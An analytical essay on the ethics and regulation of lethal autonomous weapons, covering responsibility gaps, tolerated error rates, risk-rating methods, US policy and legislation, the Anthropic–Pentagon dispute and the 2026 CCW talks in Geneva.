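Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no mistake. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow looks for someone to try in the pilot's place and rejects each candidate:

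- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. The machine also learns from experience, so they could neither predict nor control its choice. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine, as an officer does who fires artillery. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
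- The machine itself can't be a target of punishment unless it can suffer. If it could suffer in a way that mattered morally, an army would have to care about its survival as it does about a soldier's, and would gain nothing by sending it instead.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He compares autonomous robots most closely to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

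Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. When the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, however close the learner is to passing the test. Likewise, a commander who sends out a machine that is almost fit to decide for itself is responsible for what it does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds that the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors.

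These replies work well when sending the machine was reckless, but less well when the weapon had passed every test and the commander had followed every rule, because foreseeing that some attacks will go wrong doesn't make someone culpable for a particular one. But Sparrow's case was also far from the weapons of its time, which he agreed were comparable to artillery. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he accepted that his argument probably needs a richer kind of autonomy than many autonomous weapons will have. A drone directed by a language model would be closer to his case than a Harpy is, because the drone's makers can't fully predict its choices.

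Philosophers disagree about the "responsibility gap". Champagne (2025) describes one who denies that it exists and another who accepts that it exists but sees no problem in it. Some of the disagreement probably arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) separates four possible gaps: nobody deserves blame for the harm, nobody can explain the decision, the public gets no explanation from its institutions, or nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The last is the most serious for the people at risk. It is also the one a state can do most about, by giving named people the duty to test, limit and stop the weapon.

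Legal responsibility is similarly hard to assign, because a machine can't form criminal intent and the commander's decision may come hours before the attack. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be liable for crimes by their forces that they "should have known" about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a very fast machine may give no warning before the harm occurs, so there may be nothing the commander should have known. It cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make the state responsible rather than an individual.

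### Tolerated failure rates

Simpson and Müller begin their own account of responsibility with the example of a bridge. Before anyone builds it, society decides how reliable it must be, for example that it must carry vehicles of up to five tons for 100 years. They call this the tolerance level. If the bridge falls because a driver took a seven-ton lorry across, the driver is to blame. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

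Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to robots. Public authorities have to set a tolerance level and are to blame for wrongful killings if they fail to regulate. Engineers are to blame if they build a robot that falls short of the level, and commanders if they use it outside the conditions for which it was approved. Simpson and Müller conclude that if, for example, the level allows one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants, and everyone has done their job, nobody is to blame for the non-combatants' deaths. The killings would still be tragic and would still override the victims' rights, but permissibly.

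This deliberately leaves a gap in blame, whereas the gap Sparrow found was accidental. It is smaller than Sparrow's, because someone is responsible for choosing the level and someone for meeting it. The main moral question becomes where to set the level. A government that set it at one in five could make a great many deaths blameless on paper, which is why Simpson and Müller insist that morality limits which levels are allowed. If officials set a level that is too permissive, they are to blame for the resulting deaths.

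A single death usually can't show whether a weapon meets its tolerated level of risk. Simpson and Müller compare this to Mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. If society accepts hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, regulators have to count cases across everyone who took the drug to tell whether it meets that rate. Similarly, if the tolerated rate for a weapon is one wrongful attack in 100, a machine that exactly meets it will still make three or more wrongful attacks in its first 100 about 8% of the time. Thirty in the first 1,000 would be convincing evidence that a machine exceeds the rate, but those attacks would already have happened. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests before deployment. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming a rate of one in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure.

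A drug company may owe compensation to a patient it harms even if it was right to sell the drug. The same should hold for a state and the family of someone its machine wrongly killed. Paying for every wrongful death would also give the state a reason to count them and to buy better machines, though a rich state might come to treat the payments as a routine expense.

### People who gain nothing from the weapon

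People benefit from crossing a bridge or taking Mefloquine to avoid malaria. A civilian in a town that a foreign army attacks gets no comparable benefit. She didn't agree to the risk, and the army uses robots partly to keep its own soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously. They compare the situation to a world like that of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only toads have cars and everyone else walks. Somebody, usually a toad, is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian there.

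They test the objection with examples that build on the work of the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them can expect to die. A government can choose among these policies:

| Policy | Effect on individual risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people's falls to 1 in 19 million; 1 million people's rises to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
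| G | 10 million people's falls to zero; 10 million people's falls to 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone's falls to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times as likely to die, for the benefit of others. Lenman's principle forbids this because it requires precautions to aim at the safety of each person affected. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Policy H would be fairer than G if it were available.

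Simpson and Müller argue that robots can resemble G. Civilians would face a risk *r*₁ of wrongful death from an all-human army and a risk *r*₂ from an army that uses robots. If *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁, the civilians gain from the robots, just as villagers gain from a dam that might burst but is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents. Simpson and Müller require *r*₂ to be both lower than *r*₁ and as low as is technologically feasible, so being safer than human soldiers is not enough if a safer robot is possible.

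The weak point of the dam comparison is that nobody causes the floods, whereas the army that offers civilians a lower risk also creates the higher one. A factory owner couldn't justify poisoning a river by pointing out that his previous factory had poisoned it more. Sparrow makes a related point about reports that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. He thinks such consent is coerced, because the civilians can only choose which force will endanger them.

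This objection is decisive if the war is unjust, because the army then has no right to impose either risk. If the army may lawfully fight and will fight with or without robots, the objection is much weaker. The civilians' consent may not be free, but they would still be right to prefer the lower risk, and it would be perverse to deny it to them because they were never asked. The comparison is valid only if the army would otherwise have sent soldiers. If it would have left the town alone for fear of losing troops, *r*₁ there is close to zero, and almost any robot fails the test.

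An average can also hide a policy like F. Suppose soldiers in a valley expose each of 10,000 civilians to a one in 1,000 risk of wrongful death. Replacing the soldiers with robots reduces the risk to one in 5,000 for 9,000 of the civilians but raises it to one in 250 for the other 1,000, who are farmers whose tools the software mistakes for rifles. Expected deaths fall from 10 to about 6, but each farmer is four times as likely to die as before. Lenman's principle would rule this out. Testers should therefore compare *r*₂ with *r*₁ separately for each group that the machine might treat differently, which would require them to know which groups those are.

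### Arkin's hypothesis

Whether robots can make *r*₂ lower than *r*₁ is a factual question. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin predicts that they eventually will. He expects them to behave better than people, though not perfectly. A robot has no fear, anger or drive for self-preservation, and he expects it to have better sensors and to combine information from more sources in the time available. It need not share the human habit of fitting new evidence to existing beliefs. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

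His evidence is mostly about how badly people behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by needlessly hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed in some cases. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

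These figures are alarming, but they don't give a rate of wrongful killing. A robot that never abuses civilians may still mistake a farmer for a combatant and shoot him. The survey supports Arkin on cruelty and revenge, where a machine has an obvious advantage. It includes almost nothing on honest misidentification, and it is unclear whether a machine would do better than a soldier there. Arkin listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained, and wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

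CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, gives better evidence on honest mistakes. In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw four people digging on a ridge, near a place from which the soldiers had been attacked before. The soldiers thought they saw a weapon on someone's back and opened fire. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles. In the Iraq war of 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties that CNA counts (17%). People clearly misidentify targets often enough to leave room for improvement.

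But CNA also found that soldiers can get better at avoiding civilian casualties. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal daily life in an area before operations and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery. It caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions. A robot that outperformed the soldiers of 2008 might therefore have done worse than those of 2011. Anyone comparing robots with soldiers needs to specify which soldiers they mean and what procedures those soldiers followed.

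### Which alternative the robot should beat

Sparrow suggests that the right standard for protecting non-combatants may be perfection. An officer can't excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by saying that others usually kill three. But this doesn't settle how to treat errors that nobody could reasonably have avoided. Soldiers can always refrain from murder, but the soldiers in Kunar could not always tell a sickle from a rifle, so a standard of perfect identification would rule out human soldiers as well.

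Suppose that in a certain kind of mission, ordinary soldiers attack the wrong person 4% of the time, a robot 2%, the best-trained soldiers 1%, and a remotely piloted drone 0.5%. By Arkin's standard, an army should welcome the robot because it makes half as many of these errors as ordinary soldiers. But if the army has the drone and a working radio link, sending the robot instead makes wrongful attacks four times as frequent.

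The best available alternative therefore seems the right benchmark, because comparing the robot with it shows how the army's choice will change the risk of wrongful killing. If the enemy is jamming the radio and the best troops are far away, the robot may be the best option left. Not attacking is also an alternative, and often the best one when the target can wait. The benchmark has a weakness, since an army partly controls which alternatives are available. An army that neglects its soldiers' training could keep finding that robots do better.

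The standard of a careful soldier guards against this, since it doesn't fall when an army's real soldiers get worse. But if careful soldiers would err 1% of the time, the standard forbids a robot that errs 2% of the time, even where the only alternative is ordinary troops who err 4% of the time. More people then die until the troops or the robots improve. The experience in Afghanistan suggests that better procedures could shorten that wait. A state that allowed an exception to the standard should at least have to show that it had tried them.

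Field records could easily mislead anyone making these comparisons. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes that a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, so its reliability depends on where it is used. Suppose a robot errs in 0.1% of attacks at sea and 5% in towns, while people err in 0.2% and 3%. If 90% of the robot's attacks are at sea, its overall error rate is about 0.6%. If 90% of the people's attacks are in towns, theirs is about 2.7%. The robot would look more than four times as safe, even though it errs more often than people do in towns.

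Testing Arkin's hypothesis therefore requires comparing autonomous robots with the alternatives an army would really use, on the same kinds of mission. CNA recommends that states compare the rates of inadvertent attacks by autonomous and other weapons. It also warns against measuring only whether a machine follows the rules, citing an early study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash but were never at fault, because they obeyed the traffic rules and didn't allow for people breaking them.

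### Fewer errors per attack, more attacks

Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out how often the army attacks. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks and 4% are wrongful, there are four wrongful attacks. If robots halve the rate to 2% but the army carries out 300 attacks, there are six. Wrongful deaths also rise by half if each wrongful attack kills as many people as before. Robots reduce the number of wrongful attacks only if the total number of attacks grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls.

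Such growth is plausible because robots can go where a commander wouldn't risk troops, and a government that expects to lose no soldiers may order attacks it would otherwise have avoided. Sparrow thinks robotic weapons in general make war more likely for this reason. Simpson and Müller also call this worry serious and say that their two conditions don't by themselves make using the robots right.

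The example shows a problem with the paper's illustration of a tolerance level, a ratio like one non-combatant per 100 combatants. The robots do better on such a ratio because they attack 49 lawful targets for each wrongful one, compared with 24 for the soldiers. But *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the risks that civilians face from the whole campaign, and those have risen by half. A weapon can therefore meet its tolerance level and still fail the test meant to justify that level. A state could avoid this by also limiting the total number of expected wrongful deaths. A fleet that attacks three times as often would then need a third of the error rate.

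The extra attacks might end the war sooner and save lives overall, but a general who argues this should have to estimate these effects in advance and compare the estimate with what happens. Otherwise, any increase in attacks could pass as a humanitarian measure.

### Rating a weapon's risk

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, offer regulators a more general method. Against the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, they argue that predictability comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and that an unpredictable weapon with negligible effects might be acceptable. They borrow a framework from the UN's climate panel, which breaks a risk into four parts:

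- Hazard is whatever could cause the harm, such as a large warhead, a long flight out of contact, or software that keeps learning.
- Exposure is who and what is within reach, including civilians, friendly troops, bridges and groundwater.
- Vulnerability is what makes those people or things easier to harm, for example a disability or poverty that prevents someone from leaving.
- Response is what reduces the risk, from geographical limits and remote shutdown to audits and rules on liability.

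The parts interact. A long flight adds to the hazard and also changes exposure as streets fill up, and a remote shutdown helps only while the radio works. The list is useful because it draws attention to people whom a test of the software would miss. For example, an evacuation warning does little for someone who can't walk, and a certainty threshold doesn't account for that.

Regulators would then place each weapon, in its setting, on a matrix of severity and likelihood. Blanchard and colleagues give this one as an illustration, with likelihood running from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain):

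| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

On this matrix, a 15% chance of major harm is a low risk and a 15% chance of serious harm is negligible, while a 65% chance of light harm is high. The matrix doesn't define "major", but if it meant 100 deaths, a 15% chance would mean 15 expected deaths. Some armies have reportedly set casualty cut-offs that high or higher, but few people would call such a risk low. The probability column has a percent sign in its heading, but its limit of 0.20 seems to mean 20%, since 1 means certain on the same scale. A limit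 of 0.20% would be much more sensible.

The bands are also too wide for the decisions that matter. Wrongful engagement rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% all fall in the same column, although the highest is a hundred times the lowest. A weapon's rating depends on the period it covers. If each mission has an independent 15% chance of major harm, the chance over ten missions is about 80%, so the same weapon moves from low risk to extreme. It would help to use bands that each cover a tenfold range, such as 0.01% to 0.1%, and to rate every weapon over the same period, such as a year of expected use.

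Blanchard and his co-authors present the matrix as a starting point. They acknowledge that experts have criticised such matrices, and mention continuous scales as one improvement. It would be unfair to treat the ratings as their considered view of what is acceptable. But officials often copy an illustrative table when they have nothing else, and if they used this one, they would approve weapons that hardly anyone would defend.

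Their correction for weak knowledge is more promising. If little evidence supports an estimate, regulators may treat the event as if it were in the next band up. A 15% chance of major harm that rests on a few simulations would then count as high rather than low, and a maker who wanted the lower rating would have to run more tests. Someone still has to judge whether knowledge is weak, medium or strong. Where trials exist, regulators could avoid some of that judgement by using the upper bound from the trials instead of the maker's best estimate.

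### Weighing the risk against the benefit

The matrix estimates how large a risk is, and regulators must then decide whether to accept it. For this, Blanchard and his co-authors adapt a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *a*) / (*C* × *b*)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinguishing civilians from fighters, and *C* is how important the weapon is for a competing interest such as national security. The abstract importance of the principle is *a*, and that of the interest is *b*. A high *W* means the principle should outweigh the interest, so the community should tolerate little risk from the weapon.

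The paper assigns no numbers, because there is no consensus on the risks and any figures could seem arbitrary. The choice of numbers can change the result even when the weapon and the civilians stay the same. If *I* is 4, *C* is 2 and the abstract values are equal, *W* is 2 and the principle prevails. If a defence ministry rates the weapon's importance, *C*, at 4 instead, *W* falls to 1, a tie. If the ministry also thinks national security matters twice as much as the principle, *W* is 0.5 and the weapon looks acceptable.

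The formula does make such choices visible, so critics can ask a ministry why it chose 4. But it suits proportionality, which already involves weighing, better than the ban on attacking civilians, which the law doesn't let attackers weigh against national security in general. A regulator who used the formula should make that ban a separate condition that every weapon must meet, and weigh only the remaining risks.

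### Who decides, and whether those at risk have a voice

Blanchard and his co-authors want the "international community" to set the tolerated risk through a forum that includes armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations. They admit it is hard to say who belongs to this community. The people most at risk are even harder to include, because nobody knows where the next war will be. The states that build the weapons, by contrast, know what they want to be allowed to do and can send more experts.

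Opinion surveys are a poor basis for deciding how much risk of wrongful killing to accept. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a 2022 experiment in which 999 American adults chose between a remotely controlled and an autonomous drone for a strike on insurgents in a Nigerian village. With no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. When the researchers said it was slightly less likely to misidentify civilians, the odds of choosing it were about ten times as high as when the risks were equal. Telling people that officers would be held accountable made no significant difference, although in a separate survey 57% thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* that people in Brazil, Germany and China responded to information about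 risk much as Americans did, though overall support was higher in China.

These results suggest that many people would accept the weapons if they were shown to make fewer mistakes, which is roughly Simpson and Müller's position. But the Americans were choosing a risk for Nigerian villagers. A villager might also want to know why the strike was necessary, how many more would follow, and whether anyone would come to find out who had died.

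No procedure can obtain real consent from everyone a weapon might endanger, but a state could consult people who have lived under air strikes, and publish the failure rate it tolerates and the number of attacks it expects. It could also ask whether it would accept the same figures if an ally used the weapon against fighters hiding in one of its own towns. A state that would accept no more than one wrongful attack in 10,000 there, but allows one in 100 abroad, would have to explain the difference to the people abroad.

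## National rules and the Geneva talks

A limit on how often a weapon may fail protects people only if those who build, buy and use the weapon follow it. Most of the rules that could make them do so are national. Lawyers review a new weapon, engineers test it, senior officials approve it, and commanders decide where and how their troops may use it. Since 2014, states have also discussed common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

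### From a legal duty to a setting in the software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers carry out this review. They don't have to publish it, and no outside body checks it. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

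Lawyers reviewing a rifle mainly need to know how accurate it is and what its bullets do to a body. For an autonomous weapon, they also need error rates for each kind of target and setting, because the same missile may be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a town. They can make limits on targets and settings a condition of approval, but they have to be involved early, because adding a radio link or a second sensor to a finished weapon may mean redesigning it. UNODA (2026) describes work by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, that treats procurement as the phase in which armed forces specify how people and machines will interact and carry out legal reviews.

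Rules of engagement set other limits on the weapon. An order to stay 500 metres away from schools becomes an excluded area on its map, and an order about the required certainty becomes a value of *c*. After a wrongful attack, investigators should find out whether the map left out a school, the classifier made an error, or an operator lowered *c*, because fixing one stage would not correct a failure in another.

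Countries fill in these stages differently. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* reports that under Denmark's military manual, the duty to verify a target covers any information that could help. Under this rule, if headquarters had live video of an autonomous weapon's target, an officer could not ignore it just because the machine's certainty exceeded *c*. Britain's defence ministry said in 2022 that it opposed weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, but that setting a system's operating limits in advance could count as involvement. A British weapon could therefore meet this policy without anyone looking at the target before the strike.

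### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public set of rules. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published its text with expert notes. The directive covers the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not their force is lethal. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon has never clearly defined what level is appropriate.

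The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask its operator for further input (Congressional Research Service, 2024). It must also be robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again. A weapon that kept learning during a mission would be very hard to approve, since nobody could test each new version before it fired.

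Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the undersecretary for research in the first and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems such as Phalanx that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

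These rules cover time and area well, but they set no value for *c* or *H*. Minimising failures could mean one failure in 10,000 attacks or one in 50, depending on what the engineers can achieve and what the officials will accept. The officials could, and probably should, demand a figure for each weapon, but nothing requires them to publish it. The procedure's main strength is that named people have to sign, which makes specific people responsible for testing and limiting the weapon.

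The directive was still in force in July 2026, when Tan argued for updating its definitions without overhauling them. But it is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite or cancel it without asking Congress.

### Speed from the president, rules from the Senate

In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would turn much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

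The draft gives "appropriate levels of human judgment" some content. A system would have to:

- allow operators to supervise it, intervene and end its operation
- include fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- send its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets

The records could be most useful under a rule based on risk. If they included each target's score and the threshold *c* in force, investigators could tell whether the machine had scored the target too high or someone had set *c* too low. Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common. If a fault leads to a wrongful attack one time in 20, it will usually appear in the repository long before anyone dies.

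The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would have to check that systems work "against adaptive adversaries" in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Testing one weapon in one setting can take thousands of trials, so a smaller office would have to test fewer weapons or accept weaker evidence.

The draft would bar AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting as well. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted, so its main ideas have support in both parties. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but find important gaps in the protection of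 civilians. The committee has approved the provisions, but they become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs them, or Congress overrides a veto.

### A supplier that wanted limits

A company that supplies the software can also try to restrict its use. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case.

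The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains the ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

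Each side has a reasonable argument about who should set limits on weapons. A supplier may know better than the buyer how often its model makes mistakes, and a company need not sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and a commander has to know that software will not stop working during a battle because the supplier objects to the mission. Contract terms are also an unreliable way to protect civilians, because the government can buy from a competitor that asks for no limits. The terms are hard to enforce, too. A supplier may be able to see how customers use a model on its own servers, but not how they use a copy on a drone with no radio link.

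### What states agreed in September 2026

A group of governmental experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held the Geneva talks. Its task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, it officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026. But the chair had stopped the clock that evening, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September.

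The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons working together with other technology that can identify, select and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without any action by the operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari calls the report a significant breakthrough but the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. They would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair told delegates that the two wordings meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network where any of a dozen sensors might find the target, each sensor could arguably count as part of the weapon and need a legal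 review.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also recorded his understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. Under his reading, if officers have picked out a particular formation, such as one column of tanks, a weapon that divides its shots among those tanks can fall outside the definition. If they have named only a category, such as tanks in general, and the weapon decides which ones to attack, the definition covers it. This is close to the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which may have helped the United States to accept the definition.

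The draft of December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained more of the limits that a risk-based rule needs. The chair and the delegations described what happened to several of them:

| Limit in the December 2025 draft | What happened to it by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Unclear: the chair's summary mentions prohibitions but doesn't list them |
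| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with narrow exceptions | Cut |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Apparently kept, in language close to the group's 2023 report |
| No significant change to the mission by the machine without human intervention | Kept, with "material" as the test of how large a change matters |
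| Legal reviews before deployment | Kept, but reworded to allow for states' differing obligations |
| Testing and training so that people understand the weapon's effects | Softened: it must be possible to understand them |
| Investigation of incidents by the state concerned | Apparently shortened, to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs |

The chair explained the one clear deletion from the text on 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted.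 Their concern seems justified, because limits on use do little to prevent the spread of these weapons. A state that would never field a weapon itself could still sell it to a buyer with no testing programme.

The evidence is mixed on whether the draft kept the ban on unpredictable weapons, the limit that matters most here. On 3 September, the chair did not list it among his changes, and Switzerland thought on a first reading that the draft still contained clear prohibitions. But the paragraph on legal reviews moved up by one number before the next day's session, which suggests that an earlier paragraph had been removed. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. In his explanations, the chair also did not mention two other limits from December, the ability to switch the weapon off in time and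 its restriction to military objects inside a defined perimeter.

Even the December wording would have changed less than it seems to, because it mostly restated a duty that attackers already have. It would have banned weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit "as required by IHL", the law of armed conflict. It would have helped by shifting the argument to evidence. A state that had never measured a weapon's error rate over a town would have found it hard to claim that it could anticipate the effects there.

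### Why the limits have no numbers

The December draft sets no numerical limit on error rate, flight time or number of attacks, and nothing in the chair's account of the final report suggests that states added one. The delegations argued about wording rather than figures, so their reasons for avoiding numbers have to be inferred.

The most respectable reason for not setting a numerical threshold is that no single number would suit every weapon. A ship's gun that fires at missiles and an aircraft that hunts lorries in a town need different thresholds, and the same threshold gives different results when the base rate of genuine targets changes. A number would also mean little without an agreed test of the machine's probability estimates, which can be badly overconfident. Some governments may fear that a tolerated error rate of 1% would look like permission to kill one innocent person in every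 hundred attacks. Others may want to keep their thresholds secret, because an enemy who knew them could work out how much disguise was needed.

Vague words also make agreement easier. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Before joining the consensus in September, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Austria could accept the same words while insisting that people must always remain in control. The two states' disagreement would have been clear if the text had required a person to approve every attack on a moving target, or had limited missions to an hour.

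But states have agreed on numerical limits under the CCW before. Its 1996 protocol on mines, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Testers can measure these rates, which don't depend on who walks past, by laying mines in a field and counting the ones that remain.

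An error rate for recognising fighters is much harder to standardise, because it depends on the people, the terrain and the enemy's tricks. Some limits for autonomous weapons are closer to the mine rules, because engineers can measure how long a weapon stays active, how far it travels and how reliably it shuts down on time. Negotiators who wanted a first number would probably do best to start with these limits. They could require, for example, that no more than one weapon in 1,000 remains able to attack after its permitted time.

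### The November conference

The CCW's parties met in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. They had recommendations before them to endorse the elements and to choose a mandate for further work. More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties among those states.

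That was about half of the 128 parties, and the convention works by consensus, so even a much larger number could not have overruled a single objector. On Saturday 21 November the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news service Jurist reports that the experts' group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and that states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

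The United States wanted voluntary norms. One of its reasons appears in a 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, which argued that automated identification and engagement can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This is also Arkin's hypothesis. It is a fair argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against binding rules on testing, because a government confident in its weapons should be able to meet them.

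Russia holds that existing law already covers the weapons and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. An international rule would then have little left to regulate. Russia also insists that the CCW, where it can block any outcome, is the only suitable forum.

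China welcomed the experts' report and supports developing rules within the convention, as long as every state can accept the mandate. It has been more open than Russia to a ban, but only a narrow one. In 2022 it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, operate without human control at any stage, cannot be switched off, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a treaty with this kind of ban without giving up much.

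European governments share many of the same concerns but disagree about how fast to move. Austria wants a treaty soon because the technology is advancing quickly and because differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Its delegate said that after ten years of talks, another mandate merely to discuss the issue would settle nothing. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". France considered the September text good enough to accept and refine later, and reminded others that it was not a treaty. Britain wants to preserve the broad consensus and involve military and technical experts. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the November conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

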